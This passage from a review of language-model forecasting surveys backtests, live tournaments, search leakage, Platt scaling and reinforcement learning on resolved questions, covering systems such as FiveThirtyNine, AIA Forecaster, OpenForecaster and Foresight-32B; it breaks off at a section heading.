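The models themselves have improved a lot. Lu's 2025 test used 464 Metaculus questions from July to December 2024. The news service AskNews supplied up to 30 short article summaries per question, and each model answered five times. OpenAI's o3, a model trained to reason at length before answering, had the best score at 0.135. GPT-4o, from 2024, scored 0.188 with the same kind of news, and the small GPT-4o-mini scored 0.274, worse than a flat 50% forecast. o3 beat GPT-4o by about 0.05, whereas adding news had improved GPT-4's score by 0.02 in the earlier test. The two tests used different questions, so the comparison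 is rough, but it suggests that improving the model can help more than improving the search.

Lu collected the articles for 334 of the questions after the events, using publication dates to exclude later news. Lu collected the articles for the other 130 on the day each question opened, when no article could contain the outcome. The models did about equally well on both sets, which is some evidence against leakage, although 130 questions are enough to detect only a fairly large effect.

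Lu also tested a prompt that had the models write a scene, set on the day the question resolved, in which two famous forecasters discuss what happened. Earlier research had found that this kind of fiction helped GPT-4 predict award winners. In Lu's test it made o3's forecasts much worse, with a score of 0.199.

o3's 0.135 looks better than the crowd's 0.149 in Halawi and colleagues' test, but the questions were different, and Lu says only that the best models "ostensibly" surpass the crowd. The more reliable comparison is with Metaculus's Pro Forecasters. They answered 157 of the 334 questions and 41 of the 130, and the models did significantly worse than they did. Lu estimated that if scores kept improving in a straight line, models would match such experts on questions like these before May 2027.

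### Twelve models and 925 people

The other remedy for GPT-4's poor result in 2023 was to combine many forecasts, as human crowds do. In *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd*, Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues (2024) put 31 yes/no questions from a live Metaculus tournament to twelve language models, from GPT-4 to open models with 7 billion parameters. They asked each model three times within 48 hours of a question's opening and took the median of all the answers. They added no news search, though three of the models could search the internet.

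During the tournament, 925 people made at least one forecast. But the human forecast on each question was the median at about the time the models answered, so it included only people who had already forecast on that question.

The models scored 0.20 and the people 0.19. Schoenegger and colleagues compared the two averages with a t-test, which measures the gap relative to the scatter in the scores. They got p = 0.85, meaning that two equally accurate crowds would show a gap at least this large 85% of the time. The test therefore found no evidence of a difference, but it didn't show that the two were equally accurate. The scores varied so much from question to question that the 95% confidence interval runs from the models being about 0.07 better to about 0.09 worse. A true gap of 0.03, like the one Halawi and colleagues measured on 914 questions, would probably have gone undetected with only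 31 questions.

The researchers also ran an equivalence test, which they had not planned in advance. It found that the two crowds' accuracy differed by less than 0.081 Brier points, the margin the researchers had set for a negligible difference. But that margin, which they themselves call "quite wide", is larger than the human crowd's 0.06-point advantage over forecasting 50% on every question. *Foresight Arena* (2026) describes the ensemble as "statistically indistinguishable" from 925 human forecasters, which is correct but easily mistaken for proof that the two were equally accurate.

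It is also unclear how much the averaging helped. The ensemble significantly beat the flat 50% forecast, but GPT-4 alone scored 0.15, better than either crowd. In the previous tournament, GPT-4's score was 0.13 worse than the human crowd's, and in this one it was 0.04 better. The human crowd's score had worsened from 0.07 to 0.19, so the reversal probably has more to do with the questions than with GPT-4. The models also leaned towards "yes", and taking the median cannot remove an error that most of them share. Their average forecast was 57%, while 45% of the events happened.

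By 2025 models differed so much in accuracy that taking a plain median of many models' forecasts was risky, because weak models could easily make the median less accurate than the best single model. In Lu's test, o3's error was half that of GPT-4o-mini.

### Combining people and models

Averages of human and machine forecasts did well in both 2024 studies. Giving Halawi and colleagues' system a 20% weight alongside the crowd improved the crowd's score from 0.149 to 0.146. In a second experiment with the same 31 questions, Schoenegger and colleagues showed GPT-4 and Claude 2 the human median and let them revise their forecasts. GPT-4's score improved from 0.17 to 0.14 and Claude 2's from 0.22 to 0.15, but simply averaging each model's original forecast with the human median did better, scoring 0.13 for GPT-4 and 0.14 for Claude 2.

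In *AI-Augmented Predictions*, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024) tested whether advice from a language model improves people's forecasts. They recruited 991 people online to answer six forecasting questions while chatting with an assistant. One group used GPT-4-Turbo instructed to follow the practices of superforecasters, and another used the same model instructed to be overconfident and ignore base rates. The control group used a weaker model that gave no forecasts. Both GPT-4-Turbo groups were between 24% and 28% more accurate than the control group.

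Surprisingly, the deliberately bad adviser helped about as much as the good one. One of the six questions had an unusually large effect on the results, and without it the improvement was 41% with the good adviser and 29% with the bad one. The researchers made that comparison only after seeing the data. The control group's model was both weaker and unwilling to forecast, so the experiment cannot separate the value of forecasting advice from the value of a more capable assistant. The experiment also had no group working without a model. The large number of participants makes the result fairly precise for these six questions, but six questions are a small sample for generalising about forecasting.

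The data did not consistently support the researchers' expectation that less skilled forecasters would benefit most, or their worry that shared advice would make people's forecasts too similar and so make the crowd's combined forecast less accurate.

Lu's results suggest that a current assistant would forecast much better than GPT-4-Turbo, which is now an old model. The improvement in people's accuracy from consulting it might not grow as much, because that depends on whether they can tell when to follow its advice. If the model forecasts better than the person consulting it, that person's adjustments could even make its forecast less accurate.

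## Claims of top-level accuracy on past questions

One research group in 2024 and another in 2025 claimed that their systems match the best human forecasts. Both relied mainly on backtests, so leakage could have inflated their scores.

### The Center for AI Safety's bot

In September 2024 the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, released a forecasting bot called FiveThirtyNine. Phan, Zeng and colleagues (2024) said in *Superhuman Automated Forecasting* that it did about as well as crowds of experienced forecasters. They called the bot superhuman because such crowds usually beat individual people, but added that it was not superhuman in every respect. For example, it did poorly on very recent events.

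The bot gives GPT-4o a search tool and one long prompt. GPT-4o searches for articles, summarises the facts, and weighs reasons for and against the event. It then adjusts for the news media's bias toward negative and sensational stories, makes a tentative forecast, and checks it before giving a final probability. Phan and colleagues tested the bot on 177 Metaculus questions that resolved after October 2023, which they took to be GPT-4o's knowledge cutoff, and limited its searches to articles from before a set date. The bot was 87.7% accurate (±1.4 points), compared with 87.0% for the Metaculus crowd.

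The Brier scores in their technical report are less favourable. The bot scored 0.0999, worse than the crowd's 0.0952. It beat the crowd, with 0.0934, only after the researchers recalibrated its probabilities using Platt scaling, and they did not recalibrate the crowd's. Its lead of 0.0018 could easily be luck on 177 questions.

### Platt scaling

Platt scaling corrects forecasts that are consistently too timid or too bold. In its simplest form, it turns a probability *p* into

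*p*′ = *p*ᵃ / (*p*ᵃ + (1 − *p*)ᵃ).

If *a* is greater than 1, forecasts move away from 50%, and if it is less than 1, they move towards it. A fuller version also shifts every forecast towards "yes" or "no".

*AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) took its exponent, *a* = √3 or about 1.73, from a theoretical paper. A forecast of 70% corresponds to odds of 0.7/0.3 = 2.33. Raising the odds to the power 1.73 gives 4.34, which is a probability of 4.34/5.34, or 81%. The Brier score improves from 0.09 to 0.035 if the event happens and worsens from 0.49 to 0.66 if it does not. The change improves the average score only if events that the system puts at 70% happen more than about 76% of the time. A forecast of 50% does not change, and one on the wrong side of 50% gets worse.

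Language models often hedge in a way that this formula can correct. Alur and colleagues asked OpenAI's o3 whether César Cielo would still hold the 50-metre freestyle world record a month later. The model put the record's chance of surviving any given week above 99%, then lowered its forecast to 97% to allow for unknown risks. The researchers suspect that training on human feedback encourages this caution.

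Crowd forecasts can also be too close to 50%, which is why the Good Judgment Project moved its averages further from 50%. Recalibrating only the machine's forecasts could therefore give it an advantage unrelated to finding or weighing evidence.

### A failed replication and a misdated article

Danny Halawi, who had led the 2024 study of GPT-4 with a news search, ran the bot's published code on 324 other questions, all opened after November 2023. The bot scored 0.195 and the crowd 0.141, so the bot closed only about half the gap between a flat 50% forecast and the crowd. In *AI forecasting bots incoming*, a thread on the forum LessWrong under a copy of the announcement, one user found the bot's score so bad that they wanted someone else to check the replication before trusting it.

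Halawi also disputed the October 2023 cutoff. GPT-4o had information that Mike Johnson had replaced Kevin McCarthy as Speaker of the US House of Representatives. This happened at the end of that month and was the subject of a question in the Metaculus dataset.

Another critic in the thread tested the date limits on searches with one of the bot's own test questions, which asked whether Israel would attack Iran before 1 May 2024. The critic searched Google for articles from before October 2023. The top result was dated August 2022 but included updates from 19 April 2024. The article's hidden publication tag also gave the 2022 date, so the critic concluded that the bot's code would have let it through. After a user called AdamK replied on Manifold, the critic reread the code and conceded that it also checked tags for when a page was last updated. The critic still doubted that those tags were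 reliable, and offered to bet that the bot would do worse on live questions than its developers claimed.

Some of the bot's forecasts contradicted each other. It gave Iran a 35% chance of having a nuclear weapon before 2030 but only 30% before 2040, although the second period includes the first. Phan and colleagues had acknowledged that its probabilities were not always consistent. The LessWrong copy of the announcement introduces FiveThirtyNine simply as an AI forecasting bot, whereas the Center's page calls it superhuman.

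The claim spread much faster than the objections. A Twitter thread about the bot had more than half a million views within two days, according to *Contra papers claiming superhuman AI forecasting*, a critique from the forecasting company FutureSearch. FutureSearch declared a conflict of interest because it also builds forecasting systems. Metaculus offered to pay the bot's running costs if its developers entered it in a live contest.

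### Bridgewater's AIA Forecaster

Alur and colleagues at the hedge fund Bridgewater could learn from these disputes. Their AIA Forecaster runs ten agents on each question, normally all using o3. Each agent chooses a search, reads the results, and uses them to choose the next one. The agents work independently, so one may find an article or a base rate that the others miss.

Another language model, the supervisor, reads the ten written arguments and looks for disagreements, such as different claims about how often similar events have happened. It runs its own searches to settle them, then proposes a new probability and rates its confidence in the change as high, medium or low. The program uses the new probability if the rating is high and otherwise keeps the average of the ten original forecasts. Platt scaling then produces the final forecast.

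The main test used 498 questions from July 2024 that superforecasters had also answered. The questions came from ForecastBench, a regularly updated benchmark that Karger and colleagues built.

| Version | Brier score |
|---|---|
| No search | 0.1230 |
| Search with queries fixed in advance | 0.1174 |
| Agents choosing their own searches, one forecast | 0.1182 |
| Agents choosing their own searches, average of ten | 0.1140 |
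| Supervisor added | 0.1125 |
| Full system, with Platt scaling | 0.1076 |
| Superforecasters, median | 0.1110 |

The supervisor helped only because it could search. When a model only read the ten forecasts and wrote a combined one, it scored 0.1168, worse than the plain average, because it gave too much weight to outliers.

Like the Center's bot, the AIA Forecaster was slightly behind its human rivals until Platt scaling put it ahead, at 0.108 to 0.111. But Alur and colleagues, citing FutureSearch's critique, recalibrated the superforecasters' forecasts too. The system stayed ahead even when they used the value of *a* that most helped the superforecasters, 1.72. Its lead therefore didn't depend on recalibrating only one side, but it could still be due to luck. If the two sides were equally accurate, a gap of this size would appear about 15% of the time, and the researchers claim only that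 the two are statistically indistinguishable. The superforecasters' median also came from an average of only eight people per question, and sometimes from only three.

The system was less accurate than busy prediction markets. The researchers had it forecast 322 markets on politics, economics and technology, each on five dates. It scored 0.126 and the market prices scored 0.111, where lower is better. A weighted average of the two, with about two thirds of the weight on the market, scored 0.106, so the system's forecasts reflected information or judgment that the prices did not.

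### Measuring the leaks

Alur and colleagues used a language model to check 4,411 search results for information from after the forecast date, and it flagged 236. They read 502 results themselves and found that about four in five flags were false alarms and that the model had missed 9 of the 25 real leaks. Allowing for both kinds of error, they estimated that 1.65% of results contained leaks.

That percentage is a share of search results, and each forecast draws on many of them. If a question used 20 results and leaks were independent, the chance of at least one leak would be 28%. The effect on the score is therefore more informative than the rate. Removing every flagged result raised the Brier score, measured without the supervisor or Platt scaling, from 0.1159 to 0.1161. Replacing the forecast with 50% on every question with five or more flagged results raised it to 0.1166. Even this larger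 increase of 0.0007 is only about a fifth of the system's lead over the superforecasters. Leaks that the checker missed could still have improved the score.

Leaks distorted the result of another model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. It scored 0.108 on the prediction-market questions, apparently better than the market, but 17% of its news searches had returned information about the outcome, affecting 57% of the questions. It was better than the other models at exploiting leaks, and the researchers threw out the result.

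Alur and colleagues also ran a live test in August 2025, in which the system could not see market prices. By 26 August, 64 of the markets had closed. On these, the system scored 0.100 and the market prices scored 0.111. Without search, the system scored 0.361, far worse than always answering 50%. The good live score suggests that leaks do not explain the backtest results. However, they say that 64 markets are too few to tell whether the system or the market is more accurate. No superforecasters took part, so the claim that the system equals them still rests on the backtest.

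### Other ways for answers to leak

A model's training data may include events after its stated knowledge cutoff. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, asked an August 2024 version of GPT-4o when President Biden had met Xi Jinping in 2023. The model, whose official cutoff was October 2023, reported no meeting. When the researchers told it that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct date, 15 November, which officials announced only on 8 November. They caution that the answer could have been a guess, because in October the press was already discussing a visit.

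A model's release date is a safer limit on what it could know than its stated cutoff. Even after release, developers can add newer facts through the instructions a chatbot receives before each conversation. Alur and colleagues give o3's cutoff as May 2024 in one place and October 2023 in another, but both dates precede their questions.

Web pages also change after publication. Alur and colleagues used a search service to look up the share price of the fashion company Tapestry, with a date limit of 21 July 2024. The service returned the price from July 2025 because an old page contained a live price display. Searches also usually return the latest version of Wikipedia pages.

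A search engine's ranking can leak later information even when nobody has edited the pages. Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with results limited to before December 2018. The Wuhan Institute of Virology featured prominently, although it became famous only during the pandemic. Such results reveal to a model which subjects later became important. Filtering out pages that mention later facts cannot prevent this, because every page may predate the cutoff.

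The choice of questions can reveal answers even without search. Suppose someone asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100, and a researcher in 2025 tests a model only on questions that have already resolved. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so the question can be in the test only if the answer is no, and a model can infer this from the date of the test. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in Halawi and colleagues' dataset had resolved early in this way, including one on whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036. They recommend using a question only if every possible answer could have been confirmed by the date of the test.

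Questions written from news reports, as in ForecastQA, can also give away their answers, because reporters cover what happened far more than what did not. In one newer dataset, even weak classifiers answered over 80% of the yes/no questions correctly by exploiting shortcuts. One question was whether someone would find a body in a trash can on a particular block of a street in Detroit, which nobody would have thought to ask beforehand.

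Two other problems can inflate a model's score even without leaked outcomes. The model's training text or search results may include the crowd's forecasts, so a model that matches the crowd may only be copying it. A model can also score well through overconfident forecasts that happen to be right. If many questions depend on one election that is close to even, a model that assumes the same winner throughout has about a 50% chance of an excellent score. A calibrated model would do better on average but would be less likely to top the rankings.

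### Asking a model to forget

*Simulated Ignorance Fails* found a 52% gap in Brier score between models told to pretend they did not know the outcomes of past events and models that really did not know them. Researchers therefore cannot reliably test the newest models on old questions by telling them to ignore what they know, and need models whose training ended before the events.

Memorization is a problem even in tests that seem to measure only reading. *Reading or Remembering?* (2026) examines language models that interpret central-bank statements for economic forecasters. A model given a 2021 statement from the US Federal Reserve may predict that inflation will rise because it has memorized that it did, rather than because it inferred this from the wording. One check is to give the model only a date, without the statement, and ask for the outcome. But economic series are short, and a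 single year has too few quarters with different outcomes to show whether a model has memorized each one separately.

### Filtered and frozen search

In 2026 several groups tried to keep the speed of backtests while controlling what models could find. *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting* (Chai, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a language-model filter placed between the forecasting agent and the live web. The filter removes anything that states or strongly implies the answer, or that carries a later date. A simple date limit misses pages such as Yahoo Finance's price history for Apple shares, which has an old address but keeps adding new prices.

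Chai and colleagues ran five models on 61 past questions, first with unrestricted web access and then with the filter. Scores fell by 25 to 37 points out of 100, so much of the apparent forecasting with open access was looking up answers. Scores with the filter correlated strongly with scores on a live contest. However, the drop may overstate the leakage, because the filter has access to the answer and can also remove early predictions that turned out to be right. In one case it withheld an award-nomination forecast published two days before the announcement.

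Wang, Wang and Deng (2026), in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, avoided this by hiding both the question and the answer from their filter, which judges only when a page's content became public. Their agents can also search an archive of about 20 million news pages captured before the forecast date, 1 July 2026, so the pages cannot contain later news. The archive also ranks its own search results, using only documents from before that date.

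The filter withheld 16.0% of 302,561 web pages. Wang and colleagues then had it recheck 3,087 pages with more reasoning, and found that 0.5% had got through despite revealing later information. This check would miss any leak that the filter fails to detect even with more reasoning.

Search improved the scores of all eight models that could use it, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. On 54 questions linked to Polymarket, the best three did slightly better than the market price. Most of the models came out after 1 July, so some might have known the outcomes from training. Wang and colleagues think this unlikely, since the best model without search did no better than a Brier score of about 0.20. That score makes it unlikely that the models remembered many answers, but they could have remembered a few. The researchers also wrote some of the questions when they could already see the outcomes.

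Saving search results while a question is still open avoids having to reconstruct later what information was available. In *FORECASTGYM*, Tao, Li and Fan (2026) collected 150 questions from Polymarket and Kalshi in September 2026. They searched for information on each question through four commercial services every two days while it was open, and saved about 131,000 results. After the questions had resolved, every model could forecast from the same saved results.

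When Tao and colleagues reran the same searches with date filters after the questions had resolved, the results nearly stated the outcome for up to 92% of the questions. Alur and colleagues estimated a much lower figure, 1.65%, but they counted individual results with leaks, while Tao and colleagues counted questions with a leak anywhere in their results. The question sets and search services also differed, and Alur and colleagues had blocked some of the worst pages. The 92% figure is still a strong reason to distrust a backtest that relies only on a search service's date filter.

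Every model that Tao and colleagues tested with the saved evidence was less accurate than the market. Wang and colleagues' best agents may have done better against the market because they could choose their own searches and make up to 100 tool calls per question, but 54 questions are too few to be sure. Changing the search service altered a model's Brier score by up to 0.043, more than the difference between the best and worst models. Where models trailed the market most, missing public information explained nearly three times as much of the gap as misreading the evidence did.

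Saved searches also go out of date. Tao and colleagues allow a model to be tested only on questions that opened after its release, so testers must save new searches for each new model and wait for the questions to resolve.

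## Training models on how events turned out

A language model can also learn to forecast from outcomes alone, without imitating crowd forecasts. It reads a question and some news from before the outcome, writes out its reasoning and states a probability. A program compares the probability with what happened and computes a reward. A training algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters to make reasoning that earned a high reward more likely. This method, reinforcement learning, had already improved language models at mathematics and programming, where a program can check an answer at once. Forecasting questions take time to resolve, so most developers train on questions that have already resolved, but only after the model's knowledge cutoff. Halawi and colleagues had also used such questions, but only to choose which written forecasts their model should copy. In reinforcement learning, the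 model keeps producing new forecasts and learns from both good and bad ones.

### A reward for honest probabilities

Most of these systems use the Brier score of a single forecast, with a minus sign, as the reward:

*R* = −(*p* − *o*)²,

where *p* is the stated probability and *o* is the outcome, 1 or 0. Because the Brier score is proper, the expected reward is highest when *p* equals *q*, the event's true chance given the evidence. Any other forecast lowers it by (*p* − *q*)². The slope with respect to *p* is therefore 2(*q* − *p*), and the further the forecast is from *q*, the stronger the pull back towards it.

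Rewarding a correct "yes" or "no", by contrast, pushes the model towards complete certainty. Suppose that, for an event with probability *q*, the model answers "yes" in a share *p* of its attempts and gets one point whenever it is right. Its expected reward is *pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*), which is linear in *p* with a slope of 2*q* − 1. For an event with a 70% chance, a model that says "yes" 70% of the time earns an average of 0.58 points, and one that always says "yes" earns 0.70. The reward doesn't depend on any confidence the model states alongside its answer, so nothing in the training keeps that confidence accurate.

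### Why training takes thousands of questions

Honest forecasts earn the highest Brier reward only on average, and a single outcome often gives a worse forecast the higher reward. Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening and the model writes two forecasts, 70% and 90%. If the event happens, the 70% forecast gets −0.09 and the 90% forecast gets −0.01. If it does not, the 70% forecast gets −0.49 and the 90% forecast gets −0.81. The overconfident forecast therefore scores higher seven times out of ten, but only by 0.08, and the honest forecast scores 0.04 higher on average.

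The difference between the two rewards has a standard deviation of about 0.18 on one question, more than four times the average advantage. The average advantage reaches twice its standard error after about 84 independent questions. Distinguishing a 70% forecast from a 75% one takes about 1,300 questions. These figures assume that the events are all of one kind and have the same true probability, whereas a general forecaster has to learn about elections, court cases and share prices. Many questions also depend on the same few events, so they provide less information than the same number of independent questions would.

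### Preference training on ranked pairs

The startup Lightning Rod Labs, which sells forecasting models, first trained models on ranked pairs of forecasts instead of numerical rewards. In *LLMs Can Teach Themselves to Better Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and Schoenegger (2025) used two 14-billion-parameter models, Microsoft's Phi-4 and a small version of DeepSeek's reasoning model R1. They collected 12,100 yes/no questions from Polymarket and kept the latest 2,300 for testing. For each training question, the model read news summaries and wrote two pieces of reasoning that ended in different probabilities. A program ranked the forecast closer to the outcome higher, so a 4% forecast beat an 8% forecast if the event did not happen. Of the 9,800 training questions, 9,427 produced a usable pair.

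The researchers then used direct preference optimisation, which makes the preferred text in each pair more likely relative to the rejected one. Phi-4's Brier score improved from 0.221 to 0.200, and R1's from 0.212 to 0.197. To check whether these gains came from the outcomes, the researchers trained control versions on the same pairs, ranked at random. The R1 control did not improve. The Phi-4 control improved to 0.214, perhaps because Phi-4 had an earlier knowledge cutoff and learned something from the news in the training text.

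A ranking records which forecast was closer but not by how much. In the example of the 70% event, it would place the 90% forecast first in seven cases out of ten, but would not record that this forecast loses by a much larger margin in the other three. As one would expect, training on rankings made forecasts more extreme. The share of R1's forecasts with a Brier score below 0.05 rose from 23% to 33%, while the share above 0.5 rose from 7.5% to 8.5%. This helped overall because the models had been underconfident before the training.

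### Removing a step from the standard algorithm

Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, trained the same R1 model with the reward −(*p* − *o*)². For each of 10,000 Polymarket questions, they picked a random date while the question was open and gave the model headlines from before that date. They went through the questions in date order, and only once, because further passes taught the model the outcomes themselves.

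The usual algorithm for this kind of training is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model writes several answers to the same question, four in this study. The program subtracts the group's average reward *μ* from each answer's reward *r* and divides by the group's standard deviation *σ*:

*A* = (*r* − *μ*)/*σ*.

Training makes the words of an answer more likely if *A* is positive and less likely if *A* is negative. Comparing answers to the same question removes some of the noise, since an unexpected outcome lowers the rewards of the whole group.

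Dividing by *σ* works well in mathematics but undermines the Brier reward. Suppose an event has a 90% chance and a group contains two answers, 90% and 100%. If the event happens, the 100% answer is 0.005 above the group's average. If the event doesn't happen, that answer is 0.095 below. The average is 0.9 × 0.005 − 0.1 × 0.095 = −0.005, which correctly discourages the 100% forecast. After division by *σ*, the two values become +1 and −1, and the average is 0.9 − 0.1 = +0.8. Training then strongly encourages the 100% forecast, because dividing by *σ* discards the size of the error, as ranking did.

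Turtel and colleagues observed this effect. With standard GRPO, 39.3% of the forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, and many were exactly 0% or 100%. One model gave a 0% chance that Donald Trump would say "Ukraine" at least 20 times at a press appearance with Emmanuel Macron. When the researchers left out the division by the standard deviation, the share of extreme forecasts fell to 7.9%. But some answers then switched between English and Chinese or turned into gibberish, so the researchers added penalties for such text and for missing explanations. They also tried ReMax, a related algorithm that subtracts a learned estimate of the reward and doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

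ReMax gave the best results. The model trained with it on the 10,000 questions scored 0.199 on 1,265 later Polymarket questions, compared with 0.215 for the untrained model. Adding about 100,000 machine-generated questions and combining seven forecasts per question lowered the score to 0.190. The study does not separate the effects of these two changes.

The market prices scored 0.151, far better than any model. Still, the researchers simulated buying one share on each question, "yes" if the model's forecast was above the market price and "no" if it was below. After a cost of one cent per share, these bets made $52 on $433 spent. Nearly all the profit came from markets priced between 40% and 60%. On markets priced close to 0% or 100%, the bets did no better than chance. The researchers had screened the headlines for later information, but a few leaks they missed could account for part of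 a profit this small. Lightning Rod Labs later acknowledged that even subtle leakage can distort a comparison with market prices, because traders never had the leaked information.

### Questions written from the news

Prediction markets supply too few questions for much larger training runs, and most of those questions have yes-or-no answers. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, argue that yes-or-no questions reward bad reasoning too often, since a model with no insight is right half the time. They instead generated open-ended questions, which a model can rarely answer correctly by luck. One example was who would be confirmed as Ukraine's prime minister by 17 July 2025 (Yulia Svyrydenko).

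The training set began with 248,321 articles from five news outlets, dated June 2023 to April 2025. DeepSeek's V3 model wrote three questions from each, about 745,000 in all. A second model, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, checked whether the article settled the answer, whether the question was forward-looking, and whether it had only one possible answer. About 295,000 questions passed. Llama then chose the best question from each article, which left 157,000. More than 40% of these contained the answer in their own text, so Llama rewrote those passages and a program deleted any question where the answer still appeared. Dropping questions with numerical answers and questions about events before 2024 left 52,183, or 7% of the original number. The training set cost about $2,200 to produce.

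When the researchers trained Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, on 30,000 unfiltered questions, its forecasts got worse, perhaps because it learned to look for the answer in the question. Once they removed the leaked answers, training improved its forecasts. Training on 10,000 questions with all the filters applied gave better results than training on 30,000 with only the leaks removed. *Curating the Future*, a later version of the study, also reports that training on the raw questions lowers performance.

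Open-ended questions need a different reward. The model gives one answer and a probability *p* that the answer is right. It scores 1 − (1 − *p*)² if the answer is right and −*p*² if it is wrong. If the answer has a chance *c* of being right, the expected score is 2*cp* − *p*², which reaches its maximum of *c*² when *p* equals *c*. The model therefore does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and giving that answer's actual chance as *p*.

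On hard questions, however, *c*² is tiny. If better reasoning raises the chance of a right answer from 5% to 10%, the expected score rises by only 0.0075. A model trained on this score alone answered "Unknown", with almost no confidence, about 40% of the time. Chandak and colleagues therefore added one point for every right answer, which raises the gain in the example to 0.0575. The extra point does not depend on *p*, so the expected score is still highest when *p* equals *c*. The share of "Unknown" answers fell to about 4%, accuracy rose, and calibration did not get worse. As expected, rewarding only right answers made the model overconfident, so overconfident that it scored below the zero it would have got by always stating a probability of 0.

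The final model, OpenForecaster-8B, also trained on 2,000 yes/no questions from Metaculus. For each question, it received up to five excerpts from a news archive, all published at least a month before the question's resolution date. The researchers tested it on 302 questions from May to August 2025, drawn from outlets not used for training. It had a better probability score than gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model with about 15 times as many parameters. It answered more questions correctly than Qwen3-235B but fewer than several other large models. On 449 yes/no questions from Metaculus, it did better than DeepSeek's full R1 but significantly worse than gpt-oss-120b.

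In a separate experiment with 20,000 open questions and 20,000 yes/no questions, training on the open questions raised accuracy on that format from 19.3% to 22.4% but did not help on yes/no questions from Metaculus. Training on the yes/no questions improved the Metaculus results but did little for open questions. Training on a mixture of the two gave the best compromise.

Better calibration, by contrast, extended beyond forecasting. Chandak and colleagues gave OpenForecaster three standard tests of factual knowledge and reasoning, without news articles. On all three, its confidence matched its accuracy better than it had before training. Such a model could answer "I don't know" when its confidence is low. The evidence that training improved logical consistency is weaker. On sets of related questions about events up to 2028, the paper's main text reports that contradictions fell by 44% on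 one measure and 19% on another, but its detailed table gives 15% and 4%. On one check, the model did worse after training because its probabilities for an event and its opposite were further from adding up to 100%.

### Foresight-32B in backtests and live

Lightning Rod Labs trained a larger model, Qwen3-32B, in the same general way (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026, *Future-as-Label*). The training set consisted of 5,120 yes/no questions that a program had generated from news up to January 2025. The researchers used another language model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, to determine the outcomes from later news. They rewarded the model using the logarithmic score instead of the Brier score.

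In the company's own backtests on 293 Metaculus questions, training lowered the 32B model's Brier score from 0.247 to 0.179. Qwen3-235B, a model seven times as large, scored 0.211 without such training. The untrained 32B model had done barely better than answering 50% every time, so there was a lot of room for improvement. Taking the median of seven of the untrained model's forecasts lowered its score only to 0.239.

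The company also ran a live test of Foresight-32B, a version of Qwen3-32B that it had trained on a different mixture of real and generated questions, fewer than 10,000 in all. On 25 July 2025 it recorded forecasts on 251 open Polymarket questions that were due to resolve within a month. It left out thinly traded questions and those priced below 5% or above 95%. A month later, Lightning Rod Labs reported a Brier score of 0.199 and a calibration error of 6.0% for Foresight-32B, compared with 0.253 and 19.2% for the original Qwen3-32B. Market prices had a better Brier score than either model, at 0.170. No outcome could have leaked into these forecasts, so the result is good evidence that training on outcomes helps on new questions, although the company both chose the questions and did the scoring.

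### Mantic's fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b

The forecasting startup Mantic trained a much larger model, gpt-oss-120b, and gave it better research. Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)* (2026) describes the work, which used Thinking Machines' training service. Mantic used a language model to generate about 10,000 questions of the form "Will this event occur before that date?" Search agents researched each question in advance and summarised what they found. The model being trained read the summary and described several scenarios, each with a weight and a spread of possible dates. A program combined the scenarios into a probability that the event would occur before the deadline.

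Mantic trained with the Brier reward, using GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation. It found training less stable with the logarithmic reward, possibly because one confident mistake can produce a very large penalty, while the Brier reward is never below −1.

The test used questions from a Metaculus tournament for AI systems in the second quarter of 2025. Metaculus's baseline score is 100 × (1 + log₂ *x*), where *x* is the probability the forecast gave to the actual outcome. A 50% forecast scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. Training raised the model's average score from 38.6 to 45.8, slightly above Google's Gemini 3 Pro, the best of the models without this training. The geometric mean of the probabilities it gave to the actual outcomes rose from about 65% to 69%.

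The research summaries and scenario tools contributed more to the model's score than training did. When Mantic trained the model without them, its score rose by only 3 points and stayed below the 38.6 that the untrained model scored with them.

The trained model also made different errors from the commercial ones. The best combination of five forecasts contained two from the trained model and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4. Mantic appears to have chosen this combination using the test questions, which would overstate how well it would do on new ones.

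All these scores come from Mantic's own backtest, and the dates are a concern. The test questions were new to the model, but the training questions ran from August 2024 to December 2025, a period that includes the tournament. Learning how events turned out in late 2025 could help a model answer questions about the spring. Mantic's earlier strong results in live tournaments came from using its research system with commercial models that it had not trained further.

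### Training on tomorrow's events

The systems described so far give the model its evidence before it starts to reason, so training cannot improve how it searches. *FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes searching part of training and uses events that have not happened yet. Every evening, its program collects about 2,000 candidate questions from 72 websites and selects 500 that should resolve the next day, such as whether Dallas's highest temperature will be 84–85°F. The model must search the web at least once before it gives a probability. The program stores the searches and the reasoning, looks up the outcomes the following evening, calculates the Brier rewards and updates the model with GRPO.

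The researchers ran this cycle for eight days with three small models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. They tested each day's saved version of each model on the same 500 questions. Accuracy, Brier score and calibration generally improved from day to day for all three models.

About 36% of the questions had no available answer by the next evening, and the program discarded them. Discarding them wastes training data and may favour events that get reported quickly. The models could also visit Polymarket, Kalshi and other sites with crowd forecasts, so some of the improvement may come from learning to find and copy the market's probability, which would be of little use on a question with no market. Next-day questions also don't show whether the method would work for events months away, where rewards would take months to arrive.

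In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) also train a model to search, but on more than 2,100 resolved Polymarket questions. Filters block information from after each question's cutoff date. Their model is a version of Qwen3.5 that uses 3 billion of its 35 billion parameters at a time. Training improved its calibration by 30–40% and reduced its searches from 3.8 to 2.25 per forecast. The trained model beat all four frontier models in the test, including Claude Opus 4.5. But its Brier score was 0.254, so on these questions and with this search program, it did no better than forecasting 50% every time.

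### Small trained models against frontier models

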